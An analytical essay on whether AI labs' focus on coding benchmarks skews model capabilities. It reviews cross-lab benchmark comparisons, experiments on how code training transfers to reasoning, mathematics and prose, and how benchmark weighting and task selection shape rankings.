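Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) compared each Claude model's software and mathematics scores with its general score. In most generations, including recent ones, the models did better on software than their general scores predicted. They did worse than predicted in mathematics, but that gap seemed to be narrowing. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had mathematics scores within one point of their general scores, a difference too small to be meaningful given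 the uncertainty in the scores.

A month later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which showed little sign of the weakness in mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, it solved 88% of the hardest tier, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This tier was one of the tests on which Claude had looked weak in Epoch's second component months before, and Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on it in early 2026. The 88% is for the tier's second version, so it may not be exactly comparable with older scores, but the lead over GPT-5.5 doesn't depend on those.

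The FrontierMath result rules out the claim that Anthropic's attention to code has left its models behind in mathematics. It doesn't prove that Fable 5's capabilities are balanced, because a model can lead in mathematics and still underperform at it in Epoch's sense if its lead in other fields is larger.

Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was far ahead of every other model on the company's software benchmark. On Mercor's test of agents doing professional work, Fable 5 came second with 45.0%, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash with 49.6%. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the order of those two is uncertain, but Fable 5 clearly didn't have the large lead it had in software.

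Anthropic's safeguards make Fable 5's strengths and weaknesses harder to measure. The model refuses some requests in sensitive areas, and an evaluator can count the refusal as a failure or send the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. If the refusals cluster in a few fields, they will look like weaknesses in those fields.

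Later Claude models have led on tasks far from software. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on tax work, where they must go through a client's records and find issues the client may have missed. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. The top three models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, with pass rates between 9.2% and 10.8%. GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%. All these rates are low, but Anthropic's models passed about twice as often as OpenAI's best. The scores don't show whether this is transfer from coding, which also involves searching through files and checking one's work, or the result of training directly on office tasks.

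### Deep and contingent generality

Epoch's component analysis gives two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

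AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. DeepMind's AlphaGo could beat any person at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed systems that researchers had built for particular language tasks.

This difference strongly affects whether focusing on code means neglecting other fields. In the deep world, a lab could train almost entirely on code and its models would still improve at law and medicine. In the contingent world, legal skills would improve only if someone at the lab worked on them, so broad progress would last only as long as labs could pay for work on each field.

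Epoch AI took Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at mathematics, where it had made no similar effort. Epoch thought labs' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries was stronger evidence, since a lab in the deep world would have less need for such tasks. But labs might buy them even if training on them improved a wide range of skills, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

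Fable 5's jump in mathematics can't show on its own whether the differences between labs are contingent or deep, because outsiders don't know how much Anthropic spent on mathematics. If Anthropic increased its training on mathematics in early 2026, the jump looks contingent, a result of that training. If it didn't, mathematics improved along with everything else, which looks deep. The earlier gap is harder to explain if the differences are purely deep, though, because models with the same general ability should then have been about equally good at mathematics. It seems most likely that models share a good deal of ability but that some skills need work of their own.

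Epoch suggested testing this with a benchmark of an unusual task that models haven't trained on. If scores on it closely followed general capability, that would support the deep view. But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks qualify.

### DeepSeek's reported turn from reasoning to coding

DeepSeek has also been the subject of a claim about specialization, namely that it reversed its priorities. The claim comes from Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, which compares SWE-bench Verified with GPQA Diamond for 34 models from ten labs. Models that do well on one tend to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.72. Amin draws the straight line that best fits the data:

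$$\text{GPQA} = 0.513 \times \text{SWE-bench} + 46.4$$

Models above this line lean toward reasoning and models below it lean toward coding, with the distance from the line showing how much. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on SWE-bench, so the line predicts 87.8 on GPQA. It scored 91.3, about 3.5 points above the line.

By this measure, DeepSeek's models went from 11.2 points above the line with V2.5 to 8.0 above with V3, 2.2 above with R1 and 4.7 below it with V3.2. Amin interprets the 15.9-point drop as a lasting change in how DeepSeek pretrains its models, from putting reasoning first to putting coding first.

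At least one of the scores behind this is doubtful. Amin gives V3 a GPQA score of 75.9, but *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), which takes its figures from a public leaderboard, gives 64.8. With the lower score, V3 would be about three points below the line instead of eight above it, and the steady decline would disappear. Amin's scores for V2.5 and V3 may come from a different test, such as MMLU-Pro. If the V2.5 score is also wrong, there may have been no turn.

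Even with Amin's own numbers, the case is weak. Models typically lie about eight points from the line, so two unrelated models will often differ by more than ten. The next model in the series, V4 Pro, was at +2.3, back on the reasoning side, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent change. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), describes V3.2 as about equal to GPT-5 on reasoning tasks and strong at coding. If so, V3.2 moved below the line because its coding improved so much, not because DeepSeek gave up on reasoning.

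The measure also changes without any training. When Amin compared GPT-5.4's standard setting with one that lets the same model use more computing power per question, the measure shifted by 7.8 points, which is half the size of DeepSeek's supposed reversal.

Amin's results for other labs hold up somewhat better. All four Google models in the main sample lie above the line, by 4.0 to 6.6 points. This fits the view that Google gives programming only part of its attention, although models from one lab share data and methods, so they aren't independent observations. Anthropic's average is −6.9, the furthest toward coding of any lab. Much of that comes from older or smaller models and from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose listed GPQA score is nine points lower than its predecessor's, an odd drop that suggests another error. The three latest Opus models in the data lie between −0.9 and +3.5, which agrees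 with Epoch's finding that Anthropic's best models have become more balanced.

### Different leaders for different tasks

Another way to look for specialization is to ask whether the same model wins everywhere. In July and August 2026 it did not. Kaliaperumal collected results from company announcements and independent testers, and found a different leader for different kinds of work:

| Test | Kind of task | Leader | Compared with |
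|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend Code Arena | Web design and coding, judged by developers | Claude Opus 5, 1,712 | Kimi K3, 1,682 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Long repairs to software projects | Claude Fable 5, 80.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 64.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol, 52.7% | Best model from another lab, 40.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzles | Claude Opus 5, 30.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% |

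The first two rows are both about code but have different leaders. GPT-5.6 Sol also led a test of command-line work, which is a large part of what coding agents do. A lab can be ahead at repairing large projects and behind at operating a terminal, so "coding" is too broad a label for what these labs are good at.

Kaliaperumal calculated that users would gain very little from switching between models, even though these gaps look large. On 14 benchmarks with scores for the same six models, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.6% of the best score on each. Picking the best model for every benchmark would raise that to 100%, a gain of 2.4 points, and would require only Sol and Fable 5.

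But all 14 benchmarks came from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6, and a company launching a model has an incentive to choose tests on which the model does well. Four of the six models were from OpenAI and two were from Anthropic. The comparison left out Opus 5, Kimi K3 and all of Google's models. A different set of tests and models could easily show a larger benefit from switching.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Capability Frontier* that sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly would produce 54% fewer errors than using the best single model for each benchmark. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. Some models get lucky in ten attempts, so picking the model with the best record on each question would overstate the benefit. They used a statistical model to correct for this.

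That figure averages the percentage reductions in errors across benchmarks, so it gives a lot of weight to tests that were nearly solved. On a set of C++ exercises, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 99.3%, an 86% reduction in errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard test of command-line work, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 49.0%, only a 14% reduction. Average accuracy across all 16 benchmarks rose from 82.4% to 88.8%. No real selector knows in advance which model will be right. Most of the team works at Martian, which sells software for choosing between models.

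The study shows that models fail on different questions, but this isn't the same as labs specializing in different fields. Much of the perfect selector's gain comes from within a single field. On GPQA Diamond, for example, it raised accuracy from 94% to 99%. A lab's decision to favor code over science couldn't explain why one model answers one chemistry question and another model answers the next. Small differences in training data, or in how a model happens to approach a problem, would be enough to explain it.

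### A shift that every lab makes

The methods above all compare models with one another, so they can show that Claude leans further toward software than its rivals, but they are very poor at detecting a lean that all labs share.

Epoch AI's field scores can hide faster progress in one field when every lab shares it. Suppose that over one year, every lab's models improve much faster at software than at law. Scores on a software benchmark rise from 27% to 73%, scores on a legal benchmark rise from 38% to 62%, and general capability rises from 145 to 155. Epoch's formula fits both changes if the software benchmark has a slope of 0.2 and the legal benchmark a slope of 0.1. Epoch then calculates a gain of ten points in both fields. The formula has attributed the faster progress in software to the benchmark's steeper slope, so the models look as balanced as before. Epoch warns that its field scores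 all rise at the same overall pace for this kind of reason, so they are unsuitable for comparing long-run progress between fields. They can still show a sudden jump by one model, or a change in one lab's position relative to the others.

Component analysis has a similar limitation. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, points out that such methods can only find abilities that vary between the models in the sample. If every lab trained its models to be equally good at code, coding would explain none of the differences between them, so no coding component would appear. The team also notes that published studies disagree about whether language models have one, two or three underlying abilities, and blames changing sets of models and narrow sets of tests. It proposes defining 18 abilities in advance and rating how much of each a question requires. A model's profile then depends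 on which questions it can answer, not on which other models are in the sample. The team is promoting its own method, and its published profiles cover 15 older models, the most recent of which are OpenAI's o1 and small models derived from DeepSeek's R1. Still, a fixed scale could in principle show all labs moving toward code together, which a relative scale can't.

Even a fixed scale would show only that coding had pulled ahead. Whether other skills paid for it is a question for training experiments.

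## Does training for code cost other skills?

Frontier labs rarely publish experiments that vary the training and keep nearly everything else the same. Other researchers have run many such experiments, mostly on much smaller models, and a little algebra makes their results easier to compare.

### Swapping effort and adding it

Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the training effort a lab spends on skill *i*, and *S<sub>i</sub>* the level of skill that results:

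$$S_i = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} t_{ij}\, x_j$$

The number *t<sub>ij</sub>* is the gain in skill *i* from one unit of effort on skill *j*. If it is positive, practice on *j* transfers to *i*. If it is zero, practice on *j* can hurt *i* only through neglect, by using up budget that could have gone to *i*. If it is negative, practice on *j* interferes with *i*. Shu and Wei's coupling κ has a similar role but is the same in both directions. Here *t<sub>ij</sub>* and *t<sub>ji</sub>* can differ, so coding could help legal drafting more than drafting helps coding.

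Suppose a lab moves ten units of effort from legal drafting to code. Drafting changes by −10 + 10*t* points, where *t* is the number of points drafting gains from each unit of coding practice. It falls by 7 points if *t* is 0.3, by 10 if *t* is zero, and by 12 if *t* is −0.2. Because drafting falls in all three cases, the drop alone doesn't show whether coding practice interfered with drafting or the model just practiced drafting less. Now suppose the lab adds ten units of coding practice and leaves the drafting practice alone. For the same three values of *t*, drafting rises by 3 points, stays the same, or falls by 2, so the direction of the change reveals the sign of *t*. If a skill improves in a swap, *t* must be above 1, which means that coding practice improved the skill more than the material it replaced would have.

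The formula is crude. It gives the thousandth hour of practice the same weight as the first, and it treats *t* as a constant, although *t* varies with the kind of code, the training method and the stage of training.

### Code in pretraining

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, pretrained 64 models to test how code affects tasks other than programming. In one experiment, they trained six 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from zero to 100%. The rest was ordinary text. At 25% code, the average score on reasoning in everyday language was 3.4% higher (in relative terms) than with no code. The score stayed near that level until about 75% code, then dropped sharply, and the model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the one trained on none. World knowledge, which they tested with trivia questions, fell by 3.4%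 at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%.

In all of these comparisons, code replaced text. The rise in reasoning is therefore impressive, because the model improved with a quarter less text, which puts *t* above 1 for small amounts of code. The fall in world knowledge is much weaker evidence about the effect of code, because a model can't learn who won a war from text it wasn't trained on. Knowledge also fell by a much smaller percentage than the amount of text did, so the missing text is enough to explain the fall without supposing that code erased any facts.

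The effect of code also depended on when it was used in training. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then 200 billion tokens of mostly text, did 8.8% better on reasoning than one trained on 400 billion tokens of text. The researchers also varied the last stage of pretraining, when developers briefly switch to their best data. This stage improved world knowledge by 3.1% without code and by 10.1% when code made up 20% of the data. So code lowered world knowledge in one setting and raised it in another, which no single value of *t* can reproduce. The main patterns were similar at the two model sizes tested, but even the larger models had only 2.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

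*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) tested both replacing text with code and adding code to a fixed amount of text. In the first design, models of about 374 million parameters each saw 132 billion tokens in total, with code taking the place of text. In the second, every model saw the same 132 billion tokens of text, plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. In both designs, training on code made models better at arithmetic with large numbers and at turning sentences into logical formulas. It also made them worse at some other skills, including rewriting active sentences as passive ones, working out what a speaker implies, identifying the meaning that a group of words shares, and general knowledge.

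Those models lost skill even though they trained on just as much text, which looks like interference from the code. The evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. The researchers found most of the declining tasks by searching about 200 tasks for ones that got worse with more code, and any such search will find some declines that are due to chance. They checked for this by shuffling the code percentages at random. The real effects varied more between tasks than chance would produce, and the most favorable quarter was better than chance, but the least favorable quarter was not significantly worse. The sentence-rewriting result is firmer because it came from one of three tests they had chosen to study closely. Even so, models this small have little room to store anything, so code may crowd out language in them when it wouldn't in a model a thousand times larger.

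*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine pretraining mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code, but its results are inconclusive. At one billion parameters, models trained on more code tended to score lower on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another (correlations of −0.53 and −0.68) and slightly higher on a third test of the same skill (0.25). More code seemed to hurt reasoning about the physical world and help with science questions and social situations. With only nine mixtures, a correlation of −0.53 could easily be due to chance, and *The Magic Correlations* warns that results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

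A much larger experiment seems to contradict the idea that training on code improves reasoning. Researchers built a 10-trillion-token corpus for *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) and pretrained models with either the code or the mathematics removed. At a fixed number of tokens, including code lowered performance on knowledge-heavy tasks and especially on mathematical reasoning. Including mathematics lowered performance on tasks that require reasoning across several fields.

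The results may disagree because code took the place of different data in each experiment. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced ordinary web text with code, and code may well teach more reasoning than the average web page. In a corpus that already has plenty of mathematics, leaving out the code makes room for more mathematics, and few kinds of data improve mathematical skill more. Code could help with mathematics in both experiments, with *t* between 0 and 1, and still be a worse choice than extra mathematical text for a lab that wants a model to be good at mathematics.

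### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Post-training starts from a model that has already learned from its pretraining text, so practicing one skill normally adds to what the model can do. If another skill falls below its starting point, the training has interfered with it.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used mathematics instead of code, but their experiment is one of the clearest on how the training method matters. They began with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, and trained it on one set of mathematics problems in two ways. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate correct solutions from a larger model. Another worked on the problems itself with reinforcement learning and earned a reward for each correct answer. Both became much better at mathematics, but they differed a great deal on other tests:

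| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four mathematics tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Short programs (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

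By this measure, the *t* from mathematics to programming was negative under imitation and positive under reinforcement learning, with the same model and problems. Some of the changes are probably shallow. A model that drops to 2.3% at spotting invented facts is more likely to have stopped answering in the expected form than to have lost its knowledge of what is true. Some of the gains are probably shallow too, because the starting model had not yet had the post-training that teaches a model to answer questions properly, so almost any practice at answering would help. But a shallow failure to follow instructions is just as much of a problem for a user who needs the model to follow them.

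Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation. They trained a model with three billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tracked its scores on six unrelated tests. Reinforcement learning left those scores nearly unchanged, while imitation lowered them. The team looked for a quantity that would predict the loss, and the best one they found was

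$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here π<sub>0</sub> is the model before training, π is the model afterward, and *x* is a task of the new kind. The formula measures drift, or how much the two models' probabilities differ when they answer the new tasks. It is closely related to the penalty many developers add to reinforcement learning. Although the formula includes nothing about the old skills, it predicted how much of them the model would lose.

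A toy experiment shows why imitation and reinforcement learning cause different amounts of drift. The team trained a small neural network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and accepted any digit of the same parity as a correct answer. For a picture of a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Imitation might force it to answer 8 because that was the training label. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever correct answer the network already tends to give, so it can keep answering 4. The team also tested how well the network still recognized pictures of clothing, which it had learned to do earlier. Drift accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot, compared with 71% in the language models.

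Imitation can preserve old skills as well as reinforcement learning does, though. When the team wrote labels that stayed as close as possible to the network's original answers, imitating them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Imitating the answers of a model that had been through reinforcement learning also worked about as well as using reinforcement learning directly. If forgetting depends on how far a model drifts from its original answers, DeepSeek's method of combining its specialists should cause fairly little of it, because the combined model learns from answers it writes itself. But frontier labs run reinforcement learning for far longer than these experiments did, and a model could drift far in small steps over a long run.

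For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 tasks in each of six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables. They trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on one field at a time. Scores in mathematics, code and science tended to rise whichever field the models were trained on, while the other three fields improved little without direct training. The researchers think the difference arose because pretraining had already covered mathematics, code and science thoroughly, so a little training in any field was enough to bring out that knowledge. Gains from training on a different field were also much smaller on the hardest tests, including contest mathematics, where frontier labs most want improvement.

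They also trained on all six fields together, keeping each field's 3,000 tasks and adding the 15,000 from the other five. This matched or beat training on each field alone, so the combined effect of the other five fields was zero or positive. The result may look better than it should, because the researchers saved each model when its average score was highest and could have missed losses that appeared later in training.

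The difficulty and complexity of training examples can matter as much as their subject. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on a harder selection of mathematics problems, it scored 5.9 points higher on a hard mathematics contest than a model trained on the full range of difficulty, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of simple programming exercises. Both models had trained only on mathematics, so the 9.2-point gap doesn't show that either became worse at programming than the starting model, but programming accuracy did collapse partway through the harder run. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) reports something similar for models that learn by imitating examples. Researchers fine-tuned models on sets of 8,087 code examples that differed in complexity, and reasoning improved most with moderately complex code and less with very simple or very complex code.

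### Training coding agents

Most experiments so far have used short exercises with a single answer, but coding agents train on long sessions of searching, editing and testing. Recent studies disagree about how well that training transfers to other skills.

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven openly available models that their developers had tuned for SWE-bench. To stay close to that benchmark, they took new tasks from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a missing function from its description, finish a half-written one, and repair a broken one using the error messages. The team also used LiveCodeBench, which is less similar to SWE-bench. The tuned models did worse than the models they came from in 18 of 28 comparisons.

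Four of the seven models got worse on most of the tests. OpenHands LM 32B rose from 7.0% to 37.2% on SWE-bench, but its score for repairing functions fell from 47.4% to 13.9%. SWE-agent-LM-7B's score for writing functions fell from 52.9% to 5.9%. Those two sometimes failed to follow the instructions, so part of their loss again comes from the form of their answers. The others mostly answered in the right format but still tended to lose a few points at finishing and repairing functions, though nearly all improved slightly at writing them. Each model had only one attempt at each task, so the smaller differences could be noise.

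DeepSWE-Preview was the only model that mostly gained, doing better on all three Django tasks and slightly worse on LiveCodeBench. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports that the model's developers trained it with reinforcement learning alone. *RL's Razor* would predict this result, but one model is weak evidence, and DeepSWE-Preview also started from a newer base model than the others.

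Shibaev and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on one kind of Django task at a time. The models always improved at the task they were trained on, but got worse in 13 of 18 comparisons on other tasks. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to complete functions gained 14.5 points at that task but lost 22.8 points at repairing functions, even though both tasks involve the same programming language and project. Training a model to imitate a narrow set of coding examples therefore doesn't guarantee better coding in general.

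Mehta and colleagues got a very different result with broader training. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The reward was the share of requested features that worked, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. Partial credit let the model learn even when no attempt was perfect. It improved on all six coding benchmarks they tried. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that shares its name with the model above, it went from 31.0% to 43.4%, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 67.4% to 82.0%. On a set of 20 projects that can take many hours each, it finished five, up from one.

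The team compared the model's work before and after training. One task listed 20 requirements. The untrained model met nearly all of them but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of the 137 tests. The trained model put both functions where the instructions said. In other cases, the trained model tested its work against the request instead of against its own code, or took more care not to break existing features. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new facts about programming. But they mainly read tasks that the model solved only after training, so if it had also picked up bad habits, they would have seen few of them.

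All six benchmarks were about code, so the experiment didn't test whether the model's prose or knowledge of history changed. The team works at Surge AI, which built the training tasks and has an interest in their success. But if the skills that transferred were careful work habits, they should help with accounting as well as programming.

The same group had already found transfer in the opposite direction. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that training a model on long, non-software office tasks raised its SWE-bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model seemed to have become better at setting goals, tracking its progress and checking results in both kinds of work. This makes it more plausible that Claude's strength at tax work comes partly from coding practice. It isn't proof, because *t* can be positive from office work to code but zero from code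 to office work.

### Released models, before and after

Successive releases from one lab are weaker evidence, because so much changes between them, but they are the only evidence about the largest models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote worse prose than GPT-4.5, according to its users and to Altman, who blamed neglect. But the two models differ in far more than the amount of coding practice. GPT-5.2 may never have learned to write as well as GPT-4.5, or it may have lost the skill during post-training. Blind ratings of both models' prose would measure the difference in quality but wouldn't show which of these happened. A later model that wrote well after even more coding practice would be more informative, because it would make it hard to believe that coding practice strongly interferes with writing.

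GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5 come closer to a controlled pair, because OpenAI made GPT-5-Codex by training GPT-5 further on code. If GPT-5-Codex did worse than GPT-5 on subjects such as law, medicine and fiction, that would suggest interference. A better coding score would not be evidence about *t*. Keeping both versions also lets a company tolerate some interference, since people who want to chat can use the general one.

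The two lines appear to have merged since then. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) ran the general model GPT-5.4 inside OpenAI's Codex, and it solved 99.7% of their problems. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, led tests of both command-line work and long professional tasks. OpenAI evidently built very strong coding into a general model, so any interference it met was manageable, at least for the skills those tests cover.

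A disputed argument from 2025 held that Anthropic had made Claude more capable by making it less intelligent. It compared models' time horizons with their scores on one person's test of how well they solved unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell roughly along a line, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models had longer time horizons than their test scores would predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored lower on the test than its predecessor.

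Most of this pattern can be explained without a loss of intelligence. Many of the longer tasks used to measure time horizons involve programming, so extra coding practice would lengthen a model's time horizon even if it did nothing for other skills. Only the fall from 3.5 to 3.7 suggests that coding practice harmed other skills. That was a single comparison on a single test, and the person who proposed the argument called it speculative and said the fall might be noise. If there was a loss, it didn't last, since by 2026 Claude Opus 5 was far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3.

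Sharma and colleagues show that a coding score reveals little about this sort of flexibility. They gave six coding agents simple problems to solve in four deliberately strange programming languages. The agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified were within 6.6 points of one another, but their scores in the strange languages ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4. The two best agents often wrote Python programs to generate the strange code instead of writing it directly. When the researchers forbade this in Brainfuck, a language made up of only symbols, the number of problems Claude Opus 4.6 solved fell from 64 of 80 to 27.

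Skill in an ordinary language clearly helped those two agents in an unfamiliar one. Others didn't find the strategy. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went from 12 solved problems to 64 once it had a small library of helper code, but a written description of the strategy made no difference. The agents differ in size, data and much else, so the experiment can't show what kind of training produces an agent that adapts. It suggests that the value of *t* may depend on how capable the model already is.

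Coding practice may also improve skills that a lab doesn't want its models to have. Finding a weakness in a program and fixing a bug both require reading code closely and testing guesses about how it behaves. Ordinary code also contains many security fixes. A lab that removed all material about cyberattacks from its training data might therefore still produce a model that is good at hacking.

### Neglect is the better explanation

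For reasoning and agent work, *t* is probably positive. Including code in pretraining helped small models reason, and training in one checkable field often improved performance in others. For long office tasks, the existing evidence is of transfer from office work to code. Transfer from code to office work is likely but still needs a direct test. For factual knowledge, *t* looks close to zero. A model trained on code instead of history learns less history, which can be fixed by adding history to its training data.

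Negative values appeared most clearly when models imitated narrow sets of examples, and they affected neighboring coding tasks as well as distant ones. Petty and colleagues also found them for some language skills in very small models. Frontier labs can avoid much of this interference by mixing fields in training, using reinforcement learning, and training separate specialist models. Neglect therefore seems more likely than interference to explain most of the gaps in frontier models. This evidence falls somewhere between the deep and contingent views.

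The effect of code training on prose is the hardest to judge. A test suite can't grade prose, so a lab short of capacity will tend to put off improving it, as Altman said OpenAI did. Writing also depends on the kind of sensitivity to language that declined in Petty and colleagues' models when they added code to the training data without removing any text. Altman's explanation may be right for GPT-5.2, but the experiments give more reason to check writing than any other skill that a coding lab might damage by accident.

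## Do common evaluations represent general ability?

Prose is hard to score, both for evaluators and for labs training models. Anyone who wants to rank 30 models needs tasks that a program can score cheaply and consistently, and those tasks also suit reinforcement learning. Because evaluation and training favor the same tasks, scores can overstate a model's ability at work that can't be checked automatically.

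Let *v* be the share of useful tasks that a program can check. Say a model succeeds at a fraction *s<sub>c</sub>* of those tasks and a fraction *s<sub>u</sub>* of the rest. A benchmark made up only of checkable tasks then overstates the model's success across all useful tasks by

$$(1 - v)(s_c - s_u)$$

Suppose a program can check 30% of useful tasks, and a benchmark includes only those. A model that succeeds at 80% of them and 50% of the others scores 80% on the benchmark, but its overall success rate is 59%. If last year's model managed 60% and 45%, the benchmark score rose by 20 points while the overall success rate rose by 9.5.

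This effect would remain even if a lab kept every benchmark question out of its training data, because a model trained on thousands of other bugs has still practiced fixing bugs. The effect would be small if skills transferred well from checkable tasks to other tasks. Training experiments suggest that they transfer to some extent, so models probably are better at checkable tasks than at hard-to-check ones, but only tests of hard-to-check work can show how big the gap is.

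### How weights decide a ranking

A general score also depends on how much each test counts. Here are two hypothetical models:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Writing | Average with equal weights | Average with 70% on coding, 15% on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 60 | 73.3 | 82.5 |
| B | 75 | 80 | 80 | 78.3 | 76.5 |

B scores higher with equal weights, but A scores higher with the weights tilted toward coding. The models tie when coding counts for half and mathematics and writing count for a quarter each.

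An index can favor coding even if nobody chose to weight it heavily. If it averages five tests and three of them are about code, coding counts for 60% of the score and A wins by 80 to 77. Leaving a skill out gives it a weight of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, for example, excludes the firm's multilingual tests from its main Intelligence Index and reports them separately, so a model that improved only in Swahili would not move up in the main ranking. Epoch's index adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark, but its general score still depends on which benchmarks people have built and run.

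No set of weights is right for everyone. A software company could sensibly prefer A and a publisher could prefer B. An average is misleading when people read it as a measure of general ability without knowing what went into it.

### Benchmarks and the labor market

The work people do is one possible standard for choosing weights. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to 1,016 occupations in the US labor market. A language model matched about 10,000 of the tasks to the fields and skills listed in O\*NET, a government database of occupations. In a check of 90 tasks, two people and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

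The benchmarks concentrated overwhelmingly on computing and mathematics, mainly programming, a field with 7.6% of US employment. They paid little attention to some other fields in which people do most of their work on computers:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

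The imbalance in skills was similar. Benchmark tasks mostly called for getting information and working with computers. When Wang and colleagues weighted each skill by its importance in each job, these two accounted for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Few tasks involved dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. The tasks were also often simpler than real work, and 27% of them needed only one skill.

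Employment is a debatable standard for a coding agent because some jobs, such as plumbing, are physical, and because better software can speed up work in many other fields. The low figures for management and law matter more because so much of that work is already digital. Counting tasks also ignores how much attention each benchmark gets. In this sample, the Remote Labor Index, a prominent test of freelance work, contributes nine tasks, while ColBench, an automatically generated coding benchmark, contributes 860.

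Wang and colleagues think the imbalance comes mainly from convenience, since fields with clear instructions and easily verified results get the most benchmarks. That fits the selection effect, but their data show only that the imbalance exists, not what causes it. Researchers might also build coding benchmarks because they know programming well, or because companies want to buy coding agents.

### Tests of paid work

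Some newer benchmarks try to cover a wider range of jobs. OpenAI's GDPval takes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in fields such as finance, government, healthcare and manufacturing. As Epoch AI explains, each task asks for something a professional would produce, such as a document, spreadsheet or presentation. An expert in the field compares the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, GDPval had tasks in 48% of fields of work, compared with 13% for SWE-bench.

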